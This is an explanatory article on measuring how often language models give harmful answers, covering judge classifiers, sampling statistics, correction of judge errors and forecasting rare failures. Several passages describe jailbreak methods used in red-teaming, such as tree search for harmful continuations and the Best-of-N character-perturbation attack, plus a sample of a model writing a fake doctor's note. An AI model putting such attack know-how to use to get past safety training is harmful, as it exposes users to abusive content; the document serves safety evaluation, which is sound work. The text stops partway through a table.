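# Detecting and reproducing harmful outputs of language models

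## Why a harmful answer is harder to detect than a crash

Language models are programs that continue text, and the chat assistants built on them answer requests from the public. Some answers are harmful because they help a user defraud someone, they abuse a group of people, or they recommend a dangerous treatment. Developers look for such answers by sending a model many requests and checking the responses. They have to recognise a harmful response and be able to reproduce it, so that they can study it and check whether a later version of the model still gives it. Software engineers have decades of practice at detecting and reproducing failures, but much of that practice is with crashes, which are fairly easy to detect and reproduce.

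### How a fuzzer finds a crash

A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program large numbers of generated inputs until something breaks. *libFuzzer*, part of the LLVM compiler project, makes random changes to sample inputs and keeps the variants that reach new parts of the code. Its documentation includes a toy program that crashes only if the input begins with "HI!". Each correct character opens a new branch of the code, so libFuzzer can find the characters one at a time. When the program crashes, libFuzzer stops and saves the input that caused the crash to a file. It can later rerun that input without any fuzzing. Developers use these saved inputs as regression tests, which they run against every later version of the program.

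A crash leaves traces that a machine can read. The operating system records an exit code, which by convention is zero when all went well, and a signal if the program ended abruptly. Some memory errors do damage without stopping the program, so developers often compile it with a sanitizer, which inserts checks that catch these errors as they occur. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* prints a report and ends the program with a non-zero exit code at the first memory error. For a program that frees an array and then reads from it, the report gives the type of error, the line of the bad read, and where the program allocated and freed the memory. According to its documentation, false positives are not expected, and developers who think they have found one should look again.

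*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) bases its grading on these signals. The benchmark measures how well AI models find bugs. In each of its 77 challenges, drawn from 43 open-source projects, a model reads the source code and writes inputs meant to crash the program. The grader runs every input three times and gives each crash a signature made up of the class of fault and up to three function names from the stack trace (the list of calls in progress when the program failed). An input counts only if all three runs crash with the same signature, so nobody has to read the program's output or know what the program is for. Sheng and colleagues also ran the known crashing input for each candidate challenge three times, and kept the challenge only if all three runs crashed alike.

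Crashes do not always repeat exactly. In one run of the benchmark, a model submitted the same 150,032-byte file twice to the image library ImageMagick. The file caused a cycle of function calls that used up the program's stack memory, and the program crashed all six times, though not always at the same recorded location. On the first submission, the three signatures matched and the grader accepted the crash. On the second, the memory ran out at different points in the cycle, so the signatures differed and the grader rejected the file.

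### What a harmful answer lacks

Suppose a tester asks a chat model for a fake doctor's note to excuse two days off work. The model replies with a sentence about being honest with employers, then a complete note with blanks for the clinic's name and the date. The server reports success, the process keeps running, and the text is grammatical and well formatted. A memory sanitizer reports no error because the program broke no memory rules. The failure, if there is one, is in what the text means and what the user can do with it. Two careful readers might well disagree about whether the model failed, because one sees help with a petty fraud and the other sees a template that anyone could type in a minute.

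The tester sends the request again. This time the model declines and suggests asking the manager for leave. The same prompt has now produced a doubtful answer and a plainly harmless one, though the tester changed nothing.

The three-run rule of FuzzingBrain-Bench would work badly here even with perfect grading. If the model writes the note in half of its runs, and the runs are independent, three runs in a row will all contain the note only one time in eight, so the rule would discard the finding the other seven times. Giving a harmful answer to a prompt half the time is a serious fault in a service with many users.

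### The oracle problem

A test case consists of an input, the conditions it runs under, and a rule for deciding whether the result passes. With a language model, those conditions include more than testers of ordinary software are used to. In *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) count the choice of model, its settings and its prompt template as part of the system under test, so changing any of them creates a new system that may respond differently to the same input.

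The oracle is whatever decides whether an output is a failure. It can be a crash, a rule, a classifier or a person. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate the difficulty of finding one with a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". To confirm that answer, the oracle needs the rule that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. That rule is easy to look up. For most programs, though, nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort, a difficulty testers call the oracle problem.

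*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of the field up to 2012 by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In "On Testing Non-testable Programs" (1982), Elaine Weyuker observed that a tester can often be sure a result is wrong without knowing the right one. The software-testing site DevelopSense gives the example of a program that returns 4.2 for a cosine, which must be wrong because cosines lie between −1 and 1.

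A crash is an extreme case of Weyuker's point. Barr and colleagues call it an implicit oracle, which needs no specification or knowledge of the subject and works for nearly all programs (exceptions include programs meant to provoke crashes). Fuzzing works because the rule against crashing holds for every input, so a fuzzer can generate inputs freely without computing the expected output. Pastore, Mariani and Fraser say in *CrowdOracles* that, beyond such generic properties, an oracle needs some form of human input.

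Developers want the rule "The model shall not give harmful answers" to hold for every prompt, like the rule against crashing, but it is harder to apply. Whether an answer breaks the rule depends on the subject, the request and a view of what counts as harm, and people's views differ. Even for ordinary software, *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume a single true oracle, because engineers and users may disagree about what behaviour is correct.

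Barr and colleagues use two properties to compare an oracle with the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. AddressSanitizer is close to complete because it rarely reports an error in a correct run. It is far from sound as a test of general correctness, because it accepts a program that treats 1900 as a leap year. Developers can tolerate this because an error it reports is almost certainly a real fault. An oracle for harmful text can both accept harmful text and reject harmless text.

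### Sampling, temperature and seed

The second answer to the request for a doctor's note differed from the first because a model chooses its words partly at random. It writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities, and draws one token at random according to them. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. An early draw can therefore greatly affect the rest of the answer. An answer that opens with "Sorry" will probably refuse, while one that opens with "Here" will probably comply.

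Temperature is a setting that controls how far the draw favours the highest-scoring tokens. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "Sorry" with a score of 2 and "Here" with a score of 0. At temperature 1 the model opens with "Here" 12% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the figure is about 2%, and at temperature 2 it is 27%. The formula has no value at temperature 0, where by convention the software simply picks the highest-scoring token.

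The seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom generator, the routine a computer uses to make "random" draws. The same seed gives the same sequence of draws, so a model with the same probabilities at each step will write the same text. For ordinary programs, LLVM advises making a program as deterministic as possible while it is being fuzzed, and suggests a test build that seeds the generator with a constant instead of the clock. These controls help less with language models than one might expect. Dobslaw and colleagues point to evidence that repeated queries can return inconsistent outputs even at temperature 0, which happens when small numerical differences change the model's scores.

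### Judges and their errors

Human readers cannot keep up with thousands of test responses, so testers leave most of them to a judge, an automated oracle that labels each output harmful or not. There are two kinds of judge.

A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled examples to detect harmful content. Meta's Llama Guard takes a conversation and a list of hazard categories, and returns either "safe" or "unsafe" with the categories violated. The classifier that comes with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, takes a description of the harmful behaviour and the model's response, and returns "yes" or "no". A prompted judge is a general chat model that the tester prompts with the request, the response and some account of what counts as harmful, asking for a label or a score, often with reasons. A prompted judge takes minutes to set up, and the tester can change its criteria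 by editing a sentence. A trained classifier is usually smaller and cheaper to run, but changing what it counts as harmful may require new training data.

Judges of both kinds normally need to see the request as well as the response to tell whether the response is harmful. "Yes, two tablespoons is enough" is harmless if the question was about olive oil, but may be harmful if it was about poison.

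Many judges can give a score instead of a label. With Llama Guard, for instance, the tester can use the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe". Barr and colleagues call a judge that returns a number between 0 and 1 a probabilistic oracle. To turn the score into a pass or a fail, the tester sets a threshold and flags every output that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful outputs but also flags more harmless ones, so two teams using the same judge with different thresholds can report different numbers of failures.

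Mughal and Bilal also ask what someone could cite to defend a verdict, a question the label alone does not settle. They argue that "LLM-as-a-judge" describes how a verdict is produced but gives no reason to trust it. An instruction such as "decide whether this output is correct" is not a specification, because it does not describe correct behaviour, so the verdict depends on whatever the judge model learned in training. Just over half of the 83 studies in their review reach verdicts without a specification. The review excludes studies that test language models, but the distinction also applies to judging harm. A developer who disputes a label can argue from the text of a written policy if the judge applied one, but has no such text if the prompt merely asked whether the answer was harmful.

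To describe a judge's errors, we need outputs whose true labels we know, which in practice means outputs that people have labelled. Suppose people and a judge have both labelled the same 1,000 outputs (an invented number).

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Truly harmless | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of outputs that are harmful, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the judge flags, here 38 of 950, or 4%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, here 40 of 78, or about 51%.

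Accuracy alone would hide most of this. The judge in the table labels 952 of 1,000 outputs correctly, but almost half of its alarms are false, and a judge that never flagged anything would label 950 correctly. In the terms of Barr and colleagues, a sound oracle that rules on every output has a recall of 100%, and a complete oracle has a false-positive rate of zero. Real judges fall short of both, by amounts that depend on the judge and the outputs it labels.

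### Two questions for the evidence

Anyone who reports a harmful output has two questions to answer. Was this output a failure? And can the failure be produced again?

Researchers can assess an automated judge by comparing its labels with those of human labellers. This applies to harm the method that Mughal and Bilal found researchers use most often to assess an oracle, which is to check how closely it resembles a known one. However, human labellers disagree with each other, which makes the comparison less reliable. Experimenters can also reword an answer without changing how harmful it is and check whether the judge gives it the same label. Testers can detect some failures without judging meaning, for example by planting a secret string in the model's instructions and searching its output for that string.

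To test whether a harmful answer can be reproduced, experimenters send the same prompt many times under fixed conditions and count how often the answer recurs. With agents, which are models that act through software tools, they can also record a run and repeat it using the recorded tool results instead of live ones. Reproducing a failure in a deployed system requires logs of the conditions under which it occurred.

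When a rerun gets a different label, the model may have written a different answer, or the judge may have labelled an equivalent answer differently. A tester who saved the first answer can give it to the judge again to check whether the judge is consistent. Sheng and colleagues save every input that a model submits so that they can regrade a run without calling the model again. Testers should save a harmful answer along with its prompt, because the prompt may never produce the same text again.

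## Defining a failure when each run can differ

If the request for a doctor's note brings a complete note in some runs and a refusal in others, a failure probability describes the model better than "pass" or "fail". This is the chance that one run under fixed conditions gives a harmful output. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) treats it as a function of the model, the prompt and the temperature. It also depends on the oracle. Broadwater counts as a failure every answer that his judge does not label safe and coherent, including gibberish, so his failure probabilities can be higher than the chance of a harmful answer.

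Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, define the failure probability of a fixed prompt x as a sum. The model could write many different texts in reply, each with its own probability, and p is the total for the texts that the oracle labels harmful:

p = Σ Pr(y | x), summed over all harmful outputs y

Nobody can compute this sum directly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible outputs of 20 tokens. Testers instead estimate p by running the prompt many times and calculating the fraction of outputs that are harmful.

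The failure probability of one prompt is different from the failure rate over many prompts. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests once each and gets five harmful answers, an attack success rate of 5%. The result could come from five prompts that fail every time, which the tester can reproduce at will, or from 100 prompts that each fail one time in twenty. In the second case, rerunning the five that failed once each will give five harmless answers 77% of the time. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to 0 so that only the choice of prompt is left to chance. They estimate how often artificially generated prompts lead to extremely long or repetitive answers, and warn that their figures are for comparing models and do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

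### Three claims about a prompt

A tester who has seen a harmful answer can claim that this output occurred. The saved text is enough evidence, and no later run can refute it. To claim that the prompt gives harmful output with probability p, the tester needs repeated runs, and the estimate will have a margin of error. A tester can also claim that the model could write some harmful output with more than a given probability, even if nobody has seen it do so.

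Lin, Suri and colleagues, in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, a paper at the MLSys 2026 conference, call the task of checking this last claim the jailbreak oracle problem. (A jailbreak here is a harmful response that gets past a model's safety training.) The inputs are a model M, a prompt x, a decoding strategy D (the rule for drawing tokens, including the temperature), a judge J and a threshold τ. The problem is to decide whether there is a response r such that

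Pr_D[r | M, x] ≥ τ(|r|) and J(x, r) = 1

where |r| is the length of the response in tokens. The threshold has to fall as the response gets longer, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. Lin and colleagues therefore set τ(n) = ε · L_n, where L_n is the average probability of the first n tokens of a response drawn from the model, and the tester chooses ε. The answer is either "Sat", with the harmful response as proof, or "Unsat", with evidence that the search covered enough of the possible responses.

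At temperature 0 the problem is easy because there is only one response to judge. With random sampling, the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. If the model chooses among the ten highest-scoring tokens at each step, there are 10^20 possible responses of 20 tokens, and a computer checking a billion a second would need over 3,000 years to check them all. Lin and colleagues built a program that first samples responses at random and then searches the tree of possible continuations, starting with the branches that look most promising. They gave it ten minutes for each of 128 prompts. With ε at 10^-4, it found a harmful response for 7% of the prompts on Llama 2 and 95% on Vicuna 1.5, an older open model. But it often ran out of time. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this happened for 70% of the prompts, so the answer for those prompts is unknown.

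Lin and colleagues define ε by comparing the probability of one response with that of a typical response. They interpret an ε of 10^-4 as covering jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations, but this does not follow, because a typical response is itself very improbable when an answer can be worded in so many ways. If a typical 20-token opening has a probability of 10^-8, the threshold is 10^-12. How often the model gives a harmful answer depends on the total probability of all harmful responses, and a model could comply half the time without any single wording being likely.

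A harmful response found by search puts a lower bound on p, because its probability is one term in the sum. Nazeri and colleagues search for many harmful responses and add up their probabilities. If the oracle's labels are right, the total cannot exceed p, however poor the search is. They also assume that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows, which lets them count an opening together with all its continuations. That seems wrong for some answers, such as a scam email followed by an explanation of how to recognise it.

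### How many runs to make

If runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Failure probability | Chance of a failure in 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 29,956 |

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a single run can miss. They sent five models 313 undisguised requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. At temperature 0, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. Some of this increase could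 come from errors by the judge that labels answers as harmful. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless.

Once a tester has seen some failures, the next step is to estimate p. Three failures in 20 runs suggest 15%, but so few runs leave a wide margin. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of experiments. For a small number of runs, a common choice is the Wilson interval

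(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed share of failures and z is 1.96. For three failures in 20 runs it goes from about 5% to 36%. Nazeri and colleagues use the more cautious Clopper–Pearson interval, which captures the true value at least 95% of the time and here goes from about 3% to 38%. So a prompt that fails one time in twenty and a prompt that fails one time in three could both easily give this result.

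### Checking a fix

Suppose the developer retrains the model, runs the prompt 20 more times and gets no harmful answers. If p is the chance of a harmful answer on each run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 20 runs the bound is 14% (3/n gives 15%), so the new version might still fail one time in seven. The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval has an upper bound of 17%.

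If the old version failed 5% of the time, 20 runs would all be clean 36% of the time even without a fix. Even three failures in 20 runs before the change and none in 20 after it are weak evidence that the change worked. If the change made no difference and three of the 40 runs failed, all three failures would fall in the first 20 runs about 12% of the time. To show that the failure probability is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 clean runs. Clean runs alone cannot show whether the failure is rare or impossible, because the lower bound on its probability stays at zero however many there are.

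The run that revealed the failure should not count towards the first 20 runs. The tester chose this prompt because that run failed, so including it overstates both the old version's failure rate and the effect of the fix.

### When runs are not independent

All these calculations assume that runs are independent given p. Broadwater calls this a practical approximation and warns that shared model state, temporary server conditions and rate limiting can make outputs resemble each other, in which case the intervals are too narrow. In the extreme case, a service stores its first answer and returns it to every identical request, so twenty requests provide no more information than one.

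Partial dependence between runs also reduces the effective sample size. Suppose a tester sends 20 requests in four batches of five, and results within a batch have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, which leaves the equivalent of about seven independent runs. Testers can reduce the dependence by spreading runs over time, starting a new conversation for each and turning off caching where they can. However, if they spread the runs over several weeks, the provider may change the model, and they would then be averaging two different failure probabilities.

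Rewording the prompt between runs has the same effect. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective. The failure probability often changed by orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Qwen2.5-7B would fail 0.02% of the time with the original wording and 45% of the time with the worst paraphrase. Testers should therefore send exactly the same text when reproducing a failure, but also try other wordings when checking whether a fix works for users.

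### Turning many runs into a verdict

A test suite usually needs a pass or a fail for each test case. Dobslaw and colleagues distinguish an atomic oracle, which judges a single run, from an aggregated oracle, which runs the same test several times, judges each result with an atomic oracle and combines the verdicts. The three-run rule of FuzzingBrain-Bench is an aggregated oracle. Dobslaw and colleagues found no method for combining repeated runs of the same input in three popular open-source tools for testing applications built on language models (Promptfoo, DeepEval and Giskard). The tools treated each run as a separate result.

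How the oracle combines verdicts should depend on the requirement. Dobslaw and colleagues suggest that a strict requirement, such as following a specified data format, should pass only if no run violates it, while politeness might need only a majority of runs. A majority rule suits serious harm poorly, since a model that gives a harmful answer 30% of the time would pass a 20-run test about 95% of the time. The strict rule is more suitable, but its verdict depends heavily on the number of runs. A model with a failure probability of 5% fails a five-run test 23% of the time and a 20-run test 64% of the time, so a team can improve its pass rate just by using fewer runs. To avoid this, the team could state the highest failure probability it will accept and pass the model only if the upper bound on p is below it.

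### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Estimating a failure probability of 0.01% by brute-force sampling takes tens of thousands of runs per prompt. Angell and colleagues need fewer runs because they use importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the copy. An answer that the copy is 100 times more likely to write counts as one hundredth of an answer. They could estimate probabilities of around 0.01% from 500 samples, but the method requires access to the model's weights.

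A service will also receive prompts that nobody has tested. If it receives n different prompts, each with its own failure probability p_i, it gives at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − Π(1 − p_i). For a million prompts at one in a million each, this probability is 63%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a set of tested prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among a much larger number of future prompts.

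Jones and colleagues first estimate p for each tested prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities that would otherwise cluster near zero. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is roughly a straight line, aψ + b. They fit this line to the ten highest scores, extend it to find the score that one prompt in n should exceed, and convert that score back to a probability.

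For example, suppose one tested prompt in 1,000 has a failure probability of 0.01% or more, a score of −2.22, and the fitted line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast score for one prompt in 100,000 is then −1.22, a failure probability of about 3% or more. A small error in the slope would change this forecast greatly.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. If these figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by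 more than a factor of ten were off by over three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these tests defined the failure as one specific harmful sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. A smaller test sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword, and its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. All the tests drew the evaluation prompts and the future prompts from the same source.

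Later tests have given mixed results. Angell and colleagues made a related forecast from 30% of their paraphrased requests and found that it closely matched the results for the other 70%. But they split the paraphrases at random, so wordings of the same request could be in both groups, which makes forecasting easier. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method of Jones and colleagues to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

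Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three sources. The first is chance in which prompts the tester draws, which tends to make a forecast from ten scores too high. The second is that the true relationship may curve away from the straight line, in either direction. The third is that the test set may lack a rare kind of prompt that users will send, which makes the forecast too low. If one prompt in a hundred million reliably gets a harmful answer, a test set of a million will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. No method can forecast those failures if the scores on common prompts carry little information about them. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its worst scores follow the line more closely. For one small model, this cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

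Another approach is to run a new model on a sample of real traffic before release and count its failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that, in six of nine categories of disallowed content, this gave better estimates than a set of deliberately difficult prompts, but overall it did no better than assuming the previous rate would continue. The sample must also be large enough for the failure to appear, so this approach is little help with the very rare failures that Jones and colleagues set out to forecast.

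## How classifier errors distort a count of failures

The calculations so far treat every label as correct. When a judge flags three answers in 20, the tester estimates the failure probability at 15%, although some of those flags may be false and some of the other 17 answers may be harmful. More runs narrow the confidence interval but don't correct the judge's errors, so the interval narrows around the wrong value.

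### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Let θ be the base rate, r the judge's recall and f its false-positive rate. Correct flags and false flags together make up this share of all outputs:

q = rθ + f(1 − θ)

The judge in the invented table of 1,000 outputs had a recall (r) of 80% and a false-positive rate (f) of 4%, and 5% of the outputs were harmful. It flagged 0.80 × 5% + 0.04 × 95% = 7.8% of them, which overstates the failure rate by more than half. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the error depends on the true failure rate, θ. A judge overstates the failure rate when θ is below f / (f + 1 − r) and understates it when θ is higher. For this judge, the threshold is 17%.

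A tester who knows r and f can solve the equation for θ:

θ = (q − f) / (r − f)

Here the formula gives (7.8 − 4) / (80 − 4) = 5%, the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives it for language-model judges. Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones. The 95% confidence intervals based on its raw labels almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate where the judge's errors cancelled out. With the correction, and 200 human labels to estimate the error rates, the intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

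A common shortcut is to multiply the flagged rate by the judge's precision. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends it for attack success rates, and Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, use it to correct theirs. In the example, it gives 7.8% × 51% = 4%. This is the share of outputs that are harmful and flagged, so it leaves out the harmful outputs that the judge missed. To include them, the tester has to divide by recall:

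θ = q × precision / r

which brings the estimate back to 5%. As Gao acknowledges, the shortcut does not help with a judge whose main fault is low recall. If a judge catches one harmful output in five, the shortcut reports a fifth of the true rate.

### When failures are rare

Another drawback of precision is that it changes with the base rate. Gao's figures for the HarmBench classifier, a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, come from 596 human-labelled outputs. Together with its accuracy of 0.901, they imply that about 270 of the outputs were harmful and 326 harmless, and that the classifier wrongly flagged 52 of the harmless ones, a false-positive rate of about 16%.

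Nearly half of those outputs were harmful, far more than a tester would expect from a well-trained model. Suppose the tester runs the same classifier on 10,000 outputs, 1% of them harmful, and its recall and false-positive rate stay the same. It would flag about 97 of the 100 harmful outputs and about 1,580 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so its precision would fall to about 6%.

| Base rate | Share flagged | Precision |
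|---|---|---|
| 45% | 53% | 84% |
| 10% | 24% | 40% |
| 1% | 16.8% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 16.0% | 0.6% |

The last two rows show why progress would be hard to measure: a developer who made the model ten times safer would see the flagged rate fall by less than one percentage point. The shortcut would not reveal this if the tester took the precision from the original 596 outputs. When the true rate is 1%, it would turn a flagged rate of 16.8% into an estimate of 14%. Gao advises measuring precision on a sample of the same data, which avoids this mistake.

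### Small errors in the correction

The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 1.0% for the third row, but only if the tester knows the false-positive rate very precisely. The unrounded rate is 15.95%, which means a specificity (the share of harmless outputs that the judge passes) of about 0.84. Using 0.85 instead doubles the estimate to 2.1%, and using 0.83 gives an impossible negative estimate. Errors in recall matter much less. A recall figure ten points too low would raise the estimate only to 1.1%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same imbalance in a related estimator, where equal errors in recall and in the false-positive rate have effects in the ratio θ to 1 − θ, or 1 to 99 at this base rate.

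With only 326 labelled harmless outputs, the 95% interval for the judge's false-positive rate runs from about 12% to 20%, so the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 5%. To estimate the failure rate to within half a percentage point, people would have to label about 30,000 harmless outputs. They could reach the same precision without the judge by labelling a random sample of about 1,500 of the model's outputs.

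Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone, given the same number of human labels and unlimited judge labels. A judge that is equally accurate on failures and non-failures does not help at any base rate unless its accuracy is above about 85%. At 90%, it helps only if the base rate is between 17% and 83%. Even a judge that is right 99% of the time does not help when failures are rarer than about 1%. They also tested seven current models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

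*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass-or-fail test, which certifies that a model fails less than a share α of the time. The threshold is the flagged rate expected at a failure rate of exactly α, lowered to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The model passes if the judge flags a smaller share of its outputs than that. For the HarmBench classifier, with error rates estimated from Gao's 596 outputs and 10,000 new outputs to label, certifying a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence requires a flagged rate below about 16.8%. A model that fails 1% of the time would have about that flagged rate, so it would pass only about half the time. If people instead labelled 596 of its outputs chosen at random, they would expect to find about six failures, enough to show that the failure rate is below 2%. The loss from not knowing the judge's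 error rates, which the paper calls the "oracle gap", was also large in its experiments.

### Error rates from another model

The formula divides by r − f, so mistakes in the numerator grow as the judge gets worse. This is especially dangerous when a tester measures a judge's error rates once and uses them for several models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The raw labels of one judge, Mistral Large, showed Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates increased that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. The judge was hardly better than chance on Gemma's answers (its r − f was 0.09, against 0.38 on Qwen's). Estimating the error rates separately for each model gave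 an interval from −64 to +53 points, which includes the true difference but is too wide to show which model is more accurate.

Fiedler's judges marked answers as correct or incorrect, but the same problem could arise when a developer tests a model for harm before and after a fix. Suppose retraining makes the model discuss dangers at greater length, and this raises the judge's false-positive rate from 16% to 18%. If the true failure rate stays at 1%, correcting the new count with the old error rates would give an estimate above 3%.

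This assumption can be hard to avoid, even for careful users of the correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a language model to find pairs of similar points in reviews of scientific papers, and corrects the counts with error rates from 164 labelled pairs. The model wrongly matched three of the 94 dissimilar pairs, so its false-positive rate could be from about 1% to 9%. The confidence intervals allow for this uncertainty. But none of the labelled pairs compared two human reviewers, and the paper describes the assumption that the same error rates apply to such pairs as plausible but untested.

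### How repeated sampling collects false alarms

Testers looking for jailbreaks often try many versions of a request and count the attack as a success if the judge flags any of the answers. If the judge has a false-positive rate of f and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n harmless answers is 1 − (1 − f)^n. At a rate of 1%, 100 harmless answers produce at least one false flag 63% of the time. At the HarmBench classifier's rate of 16%, four harmless answers give a 50% chance.

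This rule favours search methods that make many attempts at each request. Suppose one method sends each request once and gets a harmful answer 20% of the time, while another sends 100 versions of each request and never gets one. If the judge has a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the measured success rate would be about 20% for the first method and 63% for the second. Schwinn and colleagues found this effect with Best-of-N, an attack that makes random changes to the characters in a prompt and tries up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks they tested, but the lowest after they corrected for precision.

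The formula can exaggerate the problem because a classifier's errors are often not independent. If a classifier wrongly flags every answer that names a certain chemical, it will flag the first harmless answer to a request about that chemical, so drawing more answers doesn't make a false flag more likely. Requests on other subjects may never produce a false flag. But a method that uses the classifier's score to choose its next prompt can increase false flags, since it may come to favor prompts that lead to harmless answers the classifier mistakes for harmful ones.

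Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged answers for each request before counting the attack as a success. If half of all flags are right and the errors are independent, ten flagged answers almost certainly include a harmful one. If only 6% are right, the chance falls to 46%. A simpler remedy is to have someone read the flagged answers, because one confirmed harmful answer proves that the attack worked. A comparison of attack methods should also give each method the same number of attempts.

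### Auditing a random sample

Reading only the flagged outputs is not enough to estimate a failure rate, because it doesn't measure recall, the share of harmful outputs that the classifier catches. Schwinn and colleagues had people label only outputs that an automated judge had already flagged, since most of the rest were refusals. That saved a great deal of work, but their corrected rates leave out any harm the judge missed.

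To estimate how many harmful outputs a judge misses, people have to label a random sample of the outputs it passed. Suppose a judge flags 400 of 10,000 outputs, and an audit suggests that 200 of those are harmful. People then label 300 of the 9,600 unflagged outputs and find three harmful ones. That suggests 96 harmful outputs among all the unflagged ones, which would make the failure rate about 3% and the judge's recall 68%. But three in 300 is also consistent with anything from about 33 to 280 missed outputs. Even if people had found none, the judge could still have missed up to 96.

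The tester can get more out of the same number of labels by dividing the outputs into strata according to the judge's score. People label a random sample from each stratum, and the tester multiplies the harmful share in each by that stratum's share of all outputs and adds up the results. The best number of labels for a stratum is proportional to w√(θ(1 − θ)), where w is its share of all outputs and θ is its harmful share. With 500 labels and an unflagged group split into borderline and confident passes, the example might look like this:

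| Stratum | Outputs | Truly harmful | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 50% | 105 |
| Borderline passes | 600 | 10% | 95 |
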